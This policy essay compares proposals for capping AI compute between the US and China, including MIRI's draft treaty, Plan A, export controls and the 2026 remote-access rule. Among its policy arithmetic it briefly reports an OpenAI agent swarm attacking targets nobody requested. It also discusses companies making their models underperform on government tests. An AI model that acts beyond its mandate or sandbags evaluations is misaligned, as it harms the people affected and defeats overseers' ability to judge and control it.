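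Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could escape notice. But they argue that a ban would still greatly slow the work, because intelligence agencies would probably notice any large effort and most researchers want legal, respectable jobs. A secret method would also be hard to use at scale because of the whitelist. MIRI says the remaining risk is that illicit research could make 10^22 FLOP enough for a superintelligence, and warns that large hidden clusters would increase that risk.

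This reply has weakened since the draft appeared. According to the draft, existing models as of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through inference alone. A year later, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Interviews and employment records can't reveal research that AI agents do on chips assigned to customers. The draft already addressed this problem, stating that AI capable of automating much of its own development would require controls on inference as well, which would be more invasive.

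### Plan A and shared algorithms

Plan A lets AI keep improving at a pace both governments control. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on July 9. The plan is a year-by-year story in which the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and estimates that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

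Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains how the deal would work. The two countries jointly control the supply of new chips and track down existing ones, of which the Project thinks they could find 98.5%. They move the chips to data centers that both sides audit. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those models to work on safety.

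Under a ceiling on capability, a country's efficiency determines how many chips it has left over after training a model at the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 1.5 units of effective compute. In the running example, the rich country has 10 units of compute and an efficiency of 1, so it needs 1.5 units to train the model and has 8.5 left. The poor country has 1 unit and an efficiency of 3, so it needs half a unit and has half left. Both countries can train equally capable models, but the rich country can run far more copies. If the rich country adopts the poor country's methods, it gains one more unit for running copies.

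The plan spreads methods through what it calls total research transparency. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, written by a staff member of the evaluation group METR, describes this as a system in which nearly everyone can see what an AI company's researchers see, including training code and model designs. Outsiders could also run the same experiments. The models' parameters would stay secret, even from the researchers.

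Publishing everything immediately would nearly eliminate differences in algorithms, because secrecy would no longer delay rivals. A rival would still need time to train a new model. If that took three months and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the inventor's lead would be at most about 1.3-fold. An advantage in data might last longer, because the plan keeps customers' data and part of the training data private.

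Transparency would also weaken the incentive to search for better algorithms, since no company could keep one to itself. But a discovery could be dangerous even if nobody profits from it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that companies may research new algorithms, and that a consortium of governments then decides which are too dangerous to use.

How it would decide is unclear. In the story, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning while they work, which would be valuable but would make safety testing much harder. Chinese regulators want to allow it and American ones do not. The American president and Xi Jinping argue, and both countries ban it. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that governments normally sign treaties so that agreed rules settle such disputes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that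 he would welcome a better procedure, but that transparency with case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation.

Another objection is that published algorithms would help anyone who had hidden chips from the inspectors. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted penalties for spreading new methods, much as governments restrict knowledge about nuclear weapons. The Project replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but it was open to stricter rules if they had political support. It also lists a shutdown similar to MIRI's among its alternatives to Plan A and thinks the shutdown might be better.

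### Compute shares and a collapse of the deal

Plan A would also bring the two countries' shares of compute much closer together. According to Forethought, the United States has 80% of the world's AI compute before the deal and China has 8%, a ratio of ten to one. By 2040 they have 35% and 20%, or 1.75 to one, with the rest in other countries. Total compute grows about 10,000-fold over the 2030s, while China's stock grows about 25,000-fold and America's about 4,400-fold.

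All these chips would be dangerous if the deal broke down. The Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an uncontrolled burst of AI self-improvement about five times faster. A burst that would have taken a year in 2030 might therefore take less than a day by 2040. A government that broke the deal could also immediately use every algorithm the consortium had banned.

To deter this, each country would put its data centers within its rival's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would stop working without regular permission from the other side. If one country cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centers and expect to lose its own in return. Both would keep reserve chips in storage, in the same ten-to-one ratio as before the deal.

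The effect of a collapse on the balance of power depends on who had the better algorithms to begin with. The table multiplies these compute shares by efficiency, using the lowest and highest estimates for China from the earlier comparisons. It assumes that transparency gives both countries the better side's methods:

| Situation | American lead if China's efficiency was 0.6 | American lead if it was 3 |
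|---|---|---|
| No deal | 17 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Plan A collapses, data centers survive | 1.75 to 1 | 1.75 to 1 |
| Plan A collapses, data centers destroyed | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

If China's methods are worse, the United States loses ground whichever way the deal collapses. If China's methods are three times better, the United States does better after mutual destruction than it would have without a deal, because it keeps what it learned. But in both cases, it would lose most of its lead if the deal collapsed and the data centers were left intact.

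Forethought thinks that outcome is quite likely because the threat of destruction is hard to believe. If the United States cheats and China destroys the American data centers in response, China loses its own and falls from 1.75 times behind to ten times behind. It would also wreck much of its own economy, and it might have only days to decide. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that such exposed data centers could tempt a government to strike first or seize them, especially during a false alarm.

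The Project takes the danger of a fast collapse seriously and proposes mutual destruction in response. Forethought suggests starting with the opposite policy, which would freeze the chip supply and let software improve slowly. That would leave less spare compute for a cheater to exploit. It would also keep the compute ratio near ten to one and make algorithms the main source of progress.

### The objection that Plan A helps China

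Washington might refuse to share its algorithms long before any deal collapsed. Planned Obsolescence favors the idea of transparency but concedes that it would require the United States to give up much of its lead over China and would destroy extremely valuable company secrets. The American compute advantage would probably shrink too. Forethought worries that China could then win a race if the deal failed, though it thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

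The AI Futures Project replies that publishing all research makes more sense within an international deal than as a unilateral American policy, because both sides would have to publish and could more easily check each other's compliance. It adds that the downside of publishing depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the algorithms anyway.

Another possible reply follows from the compute shares. If the United States agreed to a compute ratio of 1.75 to 1 and China had a secret threefold advantage in efficiency, China would lead by 1.7 to 1 in effective compute. Sharing algorithms would restore the American lead. Transparency therefore protects whichever country has the worse methods once compute is nearly equal. This reply is weaker if China's best methods are already public, since American companies can use those without a deal.

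China might also see no need for an agreement if it expects to catch up. In reply to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, Kokotajlo accepts that this would undermine the plan's account of China's motives, but argues that it would make the United States more interested in a deal. He thinks the country that is falling behind generally has more reason to want one.

### Freezing, sharing or ignoring efficiency

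Applying the same compute cap to each approach separates its effect on the balance between countries from its effect on the overall level of capability. Suppose both countries may use 0.5 units of compute, the rich country starts with an efficiency of 1 and the poor one with 3, and methods improve threefold a year unless the treaty stops them. After two years, their effective compute is:

| Treatment of algorithms | Rich side | Poor side | Poor side's lead |
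|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 4.5 | 13.5 | 3 to 1 |
| Freeze them | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 to 1 |
| Share them while progress continues | 13.5 | 13.5 | None |
| Share them, then freeze them | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |

If the dangerous level is 2 units, only freezing keeps both countries below it. But freezing alone also preserves the poor country's lead, while sharing alone removes the lead without stopping progress. The fourth option keeps both countries below the dangerous level and removes the lead.

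As written, MIRI's draft belongs in the second row, but in practice it may end up closer to the fourth. Inspectors from both countries would see the code for every run above 10^22 FLOP, and it would be hard to add a method to a common whitelist without the other side learning about it. Chinese and American laboratories might therefore converge on the same approved methods. But the draft protects training data from copying, so an advantage in data could remain.

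Plan A also combines sharing with limits, but it lets compute grow, so its ceiling on capability has to provide the limit that a fixed compute cap provides in the table. If hidden research continued under MIRI's draft, or the consortium failed to stop companies from using a banned method, the results would move toward those in the first row.

One contributor to Plan A, writing below the AI Futures Project's announcement, prefers to restrict the supply of compute heavily and let algorithms improve, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. That is plausible only if algorithmic progress slows a great deal when experiments and training runs are small. If algorithmic efficiency still triples each year, the compute-poor country in the example passes the dangerous level in three months.

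### Minimum shares instead of a common ceiling

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a simpler rule for slowing AI development inside the United States, and suggested that similar rules could work internationally. Each company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Because safety research also produces some methods that help with capabilities, the Project treats the total as equivalent to spending about 10% of compute on capabilities.

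The rule would also close one loophole in a training cap, that a company could use its service to outsiders as a hidden stage of training. It would bar the company from training on its customers' data or buying AI-generated data from others. Auditors with wide access to the company would check how it used its chips.

A percentage rule treats rich and poor countries very differently from a common ceiling. If each country may use a share s of its compute, the ratio between them is

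(s × rich side's compute) / (s × poor side's compute) = rich side's compute / poor side's compute

The share cancels, so the ratio doesn't change. In the example, assume that each country used half its compute to develop better models before the rule, and ignore what it learns from safety research:

| Rule | Rich side's development compute | Poor side's development compute | Cost to rich side (doublings) | Cost to poor side (doublings) |
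|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| At most 5% of each side's compute | 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| At most 0.05 units each | 0.05 | 0.05 | 6.6 | 3.3 |

Both rules leave the poor country with the same allowance. Under the percentage rule, the rich country keeps its tenfold advantage in compute, or 3.3-fold after adjusting for the poor country's better methods. Under the common ceiling, the poor country leads by 3 to 1 after the same adjustment. An American government that worries about Chinese efficiency should therefore prefer the percentage rule, and China should prefer the common ceiling.

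The two countries lose equally only if they started with the same share of their chips in development. A lab that had been using 80% of its chips for development would lose four doublings, and one that had been using 20% would lose two.

Percentage caps are less useful for keeping everyone below a dangerous level. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the rich country's 0.5 units would reach an effective compute of 2 after about 15 months, while the poor country would need about 28 months. Buying more chips would bring both dates forward, because 5% of a larger stock is a larger allowance. Even now, 5% of the 20,000-chip cluster that Moonshot reportedly rented for Kimi K3 could perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in three months at the cautious speed assumed earlier, which is four times MIRI's limit for a single run.

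The AI Futures Project would therefore have the government test companies' internal models and adjust the required shares according to the results. If better algorithms sped up progress too much, the government could shrink the 5% without banning research. Companies might try to make their models do badly on these tests, but the Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models on the tested skills and reviewing the companies' research for signs of cheating. An international version would need inspectors whom both governments trusted with even more access. If the two countries had not prepared such inspections in advance, they might have to shut down most of their AI chips until the inspections were ready.

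## How beliefs about efficiency affect Washington and Beijing

MIRI's draft and Plan A both need the consent of two governments that can't fully see each other's methods. Estimates of Chinese efficiency run from about 0.6 to 3 times American efficiency, so well-informed American and Chinese negotiators could disagree about who would lead with equal compute. Neither government appears to have taken a public position on a common compute cap, or to have given efficiency as a reason for accepting or refusing one, so their likely attitudes have to be inferred from their interests.

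### What each belief implies

Suppose a treaty would limit both countries to the same total compute, at a level low enough to bind both. The table is reasoning from the running example, not observed behavior:

| Belief | How the cap looks to Washington | How the cap looks to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese methods are better and will stay better | The United States falls from first place to second | China takes the lead |
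| Methods are equal, or each side soon copies the other | The American lead disappears | China draws level |
| Automated research will soon make compute decisive | The United States gives up its advantage just as it becomes most valuable | The United States can no longer pull away for good |

The cap improves China's relative position in every row because China starts with fewer chips. As in the basic model, efficiency affects the two countries' final positions but not how far the cap moves them, which is 3.3 doublings in the running example.

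A government that valued every doubling of its lead equally would therefore dislike the cap just as much whatever it believed about Chinese methods. The belief matters to a government that thinks falling behind is much worse than losing a lead. Let R be the value Washington places on the cap's reduction in danger from AI, L the cost of losing its lead, B the further cost of falling behind, and p the probability that China has better methods and can keep them. Washington should accept if

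R > L + p × B

Suppose that L is 4 and B is 6, in arbitrary units. Washington's belief about efficiency then affects its decision only when R is between 4 and 10. At an R of 6, for example, it should accept if p is below one third. It should refuse an R of 3 even if it is certain that methods are equal, and accept an R of 12 even if it is certain that China's are better.

Automated research raises both L and R, since a lead might become permanent and faster progress is harder to control. The third belief can make an American government more or less willing to accept a cap, depending on which of these prospects it fears more. A cap only on single training runs would leave the United States most of its compute for automated research, so Washington would find it easier to accept and Beijing would gain less from it.

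Washington and Beijing may disagree about whose methods are more efficient. If each is confident that its own are better, both expect to lead under equal compute, and a deal is easier to reach. If each suspects that the other's are better, both may refuse, although at least one must be wrong. American officials who think their companies' unpublished methods are the best have less reason to fear a common cap than officials who believed the headlines about DeepSeek.

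### Waiting for more chips

A country that expects to catch up in chips has less reason to accept a cap now. Suppose that American compute would grow from 10 units to 60 by 2030 without a cap, and that the treaty would hold both countries to 1 unit, China's current stock. Under tight export controls, Rhodium's scenarios put the 2030 gap at 17:1 if Chinese factories expand slowly and 5:1 if they expand well:

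| Beijing's expectation | Chinese compute in 2030 without a cap | Compute China gives up (doublings) | Ground China gains on the United States (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories expand slowly | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Factories expand well | 12 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

Optimism about China's factories doubles the loss Beijing expects from the cap and reduces the relative gain it expects by almost half. It would also make Beijing prefer a cap that takes effect later, or one that lets both countries add the same fixed amount of compute each year.

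There is some basis for optimism about China's chip supply. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told a House committee that Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90% before 2023. Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Chinese foundries were aiming to raise advanced production fivefold within one to two years. But Chan also expected individual Chinese chips to stay well behind American ones for the foreseeable future, and output targets are a poor guide to how many usable chips the factories will produce.

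Export controls widen the compute gap in the near term, so a common cap offers China more. Chan argues that they have also pushed China to build its own supply chain faster, which would improve its prospects without a deal in later years. A Chinese planner who accepts both points might conclude that the next few years will be the hardest and that waiting is worthwhile. But waiting would look like a mistake to a planner who also believes that automated research will settle the contest within those years.

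### Reasons to misstate efficiency

Any claim that China makes about its efficiency has one effect on the debate over export controls and another on talks about a cap:

| Chinese claim | Effect on the export control debate | Effect on talks about a cap |
|---|---|---|
| High efficiency | Suggests that the controls have failed | Makes Washington fear trailing under equal compute |
| Low efficiency | Suggests that the controls work | Supports a request for more compute |

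Countries would be most tempted to understate their efficiency if a treaty adjusted compute caps for it. Suppose negotiators wanted each country to have 1.5 units of effective compute. The United States, with an efficiency of 1, would get 1.5 units of physical compute, and China, with an efficiency of 3, would get 0.5. If China convinced inspectors that its efficiency was also 1, it would get 1.5 units of physical compute, which would give it 4.5 units of effective compute. American companies would have the same incentive to understate their efficiency, and perhaps a better chance of convincing inspectors, because they publish less about their methods.

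A common cap removes that incentive because both countries get the same limit whatever they claim, but someone still has to choose the limit. Suppose the dangerous level is 2 units of effective compute and everyone believes that both countries have an efficiency of 1. A cap just under 2 units of compute then looks safe. If China's efficiency is actually 3, it could reach almost 6 units of effective compute under that cap. Either country could understate its efficiency to get a looser cap, even if it sincerely wants the other one restrained.

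Inspectors could catch some of this by having each country train a small model with the same compute and comparing the results. But a country could hold back its best methods during the test, and a small run would understate the benefit of any method that works better at large scale.

Some Americans have supported export controls because they believe Chinese methods are good, and others because they believe the methods are borrowed. In 2025, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success made export controls even more important. In 2026, American agencies argued that China owed much of its apparent efficiency to distillation, and they also wanted tighter restrictions. The two beliefs have opposite implications for a common cap, because borrowed methods would give China no lead under equal compute. American officials do not seem to have said so publicly.

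Because every audience hears the same claim, a government might prefer to avoid clear statements. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay by Barath Harithas on export controls, describes opacity as a likely Chinese strategy. Reasoning as a Chinese planner would, Harithas argues that the weaker side will hide both its weaknesses and its strengths. China might keep factory output secret, disguise large chip clusters inside sites that use a lot of power, such as aluminum smelters, and conceal breakthroughs until they are fully developed. Washington might learn of major advances only one or two years later.

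Harithas also expects misdirection from China. Its national computing network had a target of 300 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second), about a thirtieth of the capacity he attributes to five American AI companies at the end of 2024. He suggests that China may have chosen this target to look ambitious without provoking a strong American response. Meanwhile, it would work on algorithms that need less compute, making the controls less relevant.

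By the earlier formula for delayed copying, a two-year delay of this kind would give China a lead of 9 to 1 under a common cap if its methods improved threefold a year, and 2.5 to 1 if they improved 1.57-fold a year.

The essay is a thought experiment and offers no evidence that Beijing has adopted such a plan for algorithms. The behavior of Chinese laboratories so far is mostly evidence against it, since DeepSeek and Moonshot still publish their methods. DeepSeek did leave its chips out of the V4 report, but fear of American enforcement explains that more simply than a national strategy of deception does.

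Efficiency also makes cheating easier to hide. A country that is three times as efficient can train the same model on a secret cluster a third as large. *Akash's Shortform* quotes a passage, apparently by a leading AI developer, warning that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that whoever secretly continues during a pause could take the lead. A government that believes its rival is efficient should therefore demand stricter inspections as well as a lower cap, and the inspections may be harder to agree on.

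### Slowing down and keeping the lead

In the September essay, the most prominent American proposal for slowing AI, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination could provide this time without the United States losing its lead. He called for pacing because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

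*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. He expected such measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again combined coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls." He outlined American legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human help. He called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

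Some arithmetic shows why Amodei wants both. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed. China gains half a month each month and catches up after 14 months. By then, the slowdown has delayed the American frontier by only seven months. Delaying it by a full year would take two years at half speed. If export controls also slowed China to half speed, the United States would keep its lead throughout. This calculation probably overstates the danger, since some of China's progress depends on American models and would slow with them. But it explains Rhodium Group's observation that, on this view, the United States can safely pace itself only if China slows down in parallel.

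Amodei's plan includes export controls that would increase the American compute advantage, which a common cap would take away. In a 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider, Amodei said that the worry about a race was what would happen if the United States and China were equally matched. If both countries had similar methods, a common cap would make them equally matched, although it would also limit how fast either could race. Someone with this worry could therefore reject the cap without believing that China is more efficient.

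Anthropic has made the same argument. Chhabra (2025) testified for the company in the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls compute the most important ingredient for frontier models. Despite Anthropic's commercial interest, this view is plausible. If it is right, the third row of the table describes the American position better than the first.

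Rhodium's December paper describes a camp of American opponents of tighter controls around Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until the board asked him to resign in November. Huang and others treat recursive self-improvement as another step in normal AI development and argue that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance. They think Washington should keep Chinese companies dependent on American compute so that it can use that dependence as leverage.

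That argument is about controls on China alone, but China's dependence on American chips would also make a common cap easier to enforce. An American cloud company knows how many chips a Chinese customer rents and can turn them off. A China with its own factories and chips would have more ways to evade a limit. But a China that relied on rented American chips might reasonably fear that Washington would enforce the cap on China and not on itself.

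American policy has moved between the two camps. In January 2026, President Trump was easing the ban on advanced chip exports to let Nvidia sell H200 processors to China. Amodei called the sales "crazy" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). By November, the administration was closing the market for rented chips. Rhodium expects policy to remain inconsistent, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and the influence of its technology advisers rises and falls.

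New evidence about Chinese models changed beliefs in Washington. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, writes that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022. The lead then shrank to months as China improved its algorithms and quickly followed American advances. After Moonshot and Alibaba released new models in July 2026, it seemed to be down to weeks, which surprised many people in Washington. (Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post.) Officials and analysts then debated how tightly to control access to American models, whether to restrict Chinese models in the United States, and how to promote American AI abroad. The smaller gap led them to discuss ways of competing, and Chow does not list a limit shared by both countries among the options.

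Trump's remarks suggest that he is unlikely to accept such a limit. On the day after Amodei's September essay, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins," according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). That suggests a very high L in the formula. If L already exceeds R, Washington would refuse a common cap even if it were certain that Chinese methods were no better than American ones.

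### The November rule on rented chips

On November 19, 2026, the United States extended its chip controls to computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to export advanced chips to any data center that will supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau thinks chips are likely to be diverted, but exempts American companies that report their shipments. Online retailers and social media companies may still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

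The rule sets its limit in "total processing performance," which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit is 12 million for the Chinese customers of one data center, or of several linked to work as one. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s.

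This rule caps compute on one side, and how much it restrains that side depends partly on Chinese efficiency. At the speed of DeepSeek's V3 run, 760 such chips would have needed about five months to train V3 and well over a year to train V4-Pro. The cluster that Moonshot reportedly rented for Kimi K3 is about 26 times the limit. A Chinese developer could therefore use rented chips within the limit to train a model of V3's class, but not to keep up with the frontier. Like any fixed limit, this one will become less binding as methods improve.

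Chinese companies could also rent smaller numbers of chips at several unlinked data centers. Inference can be spread out this way more easily than a large training run, so the rule is likely to restrict training more than inference.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule's restrictions will undermine the ability of companies in countries of concern to train advanced models. It cites weapons development, cyber-espionage, algorithmic theft and disinformation as dangers, and says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Data centers that already supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license, so the effect on Chinese developers will not be clear before mid-February 2027.

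### Beijing's responses

Chinese officials treated Amodei's September essay as part of the same American effort. According to Stan, China's Commerce Ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI." Stan notes that the ministry was responding to a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. In these statements, neither ministry said whether China would accept a limit that also applied to American companies.

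Chinese experts focused on Amodei's combination of cooperation and containment. In People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a report from the state-run Global Times, the technology analyst Xiang Ligang called his argument contradictory. Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually require China's cooperation, but he also wanted to restrict its chips and computing power and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest in limiting Chinese competitors.

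The two aims are compatible in principle. A country can weaken a rival before negotiating with it, and a larger compute gap would give China more to gain from a common cap. But a rival that expects to negotiate from a permanently weaker position has little reason to trust the process. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States was restricting China's access to frontier compute. Amodei's answer seems to be that China would cooperate because it also fears losing control of AI. That fear could be enough for China to share safety research or report incidents, but Beijing would have to value the reduction in danger very highly to accept a limit that left the American compute advantage in place.

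Chinese officials show signs of taking the danger seriously. ABC News reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security called for China to speed up work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Xi has called for a global framework for AI governance and presented China as a leader in open-source AI. Beijing would have reason to favor international rules, since common limits would usually restrict the United States more. But China risks little by supporting governance in general while Washington opposes it, so these statements are weak evidence that China would accept a cap on its own compute.

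China's industrial policy is evidence of the opposite. Chan reports that the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led export controls, particularly in semiconductors. A low cap on each country's total stock of AI chips would leave the new factories with few to make for the Chinese market. A cap on single training runs would fit Chinese policy much better. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers want AI mainly for manufacturing, health care and other services, and are not trying to build human-level AI. If so, they would lose little by limiting the largest training runs but a lot by limiting inference.

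That would make an agreement to cap single training runs look promising, since Washington would also prefer it to a cap on total compute. But if Beijing came to hold the third belief, that automated research would soon decide the contest, it would no longer be attracted to a cap that left the United States with several times as many chips for research. Chan testified in April, before the acceleration that alarmed Amodei, and Chinese policymakers may have changed their priorities since.

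Chan told the committee that Chinese laboratories work on efficiency "largely out of necessity," because they lack chips and capital. Beijing could use this account to argue that export controls backfire, or that China needs more compute. But in talks about a common cap, the account would also reassure Washington, because the cap would give American laboratories the same need to work on efficiency.

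### What the two governments have agreed

As far as the public accounts show, the agreements of autumn 2026 do not address compute. During Xi's state visit in September, the two countries set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a communication channel for incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced both, using the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence." *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the announcement does not define an incident.

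Michael Kratsios of the White House immediately set a limit on the dialogue, writing that it must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control." His objection is to international authority over AI in general, so it would apply to a common cap even if China had no advantage in efficiency. An agreement between two governments might avoid the objection if it created no new institution, but someone would still have to inspect American data centers.

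The second agreement came in November, when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). He counted this among the major achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the understanding as covering major military strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

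Bessent's department was also responsible for the rule on rented chips, which took effect the day before he described the Shenzhen agreement. He had pressed for the incident channel at talks before the September summit too. So the United States is already doing roughly what Amodei recommended, restricting Chinese compute while talking to China about AI risk. Beijing has kept talking despite its complaints.

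That is a modest sign that export controls do not rule out cooperation, but the subjects were easier than a common compute cap. Neither country has to give up chips to report incidents or keep officers in charge of weapons, and the negotiators did not need to agree on whose algorithms were better. A common cap would require the United States to give up most of its compute advantage. Both governments would also have to accept a limit whose effect depends on methods that each has reason to hide.
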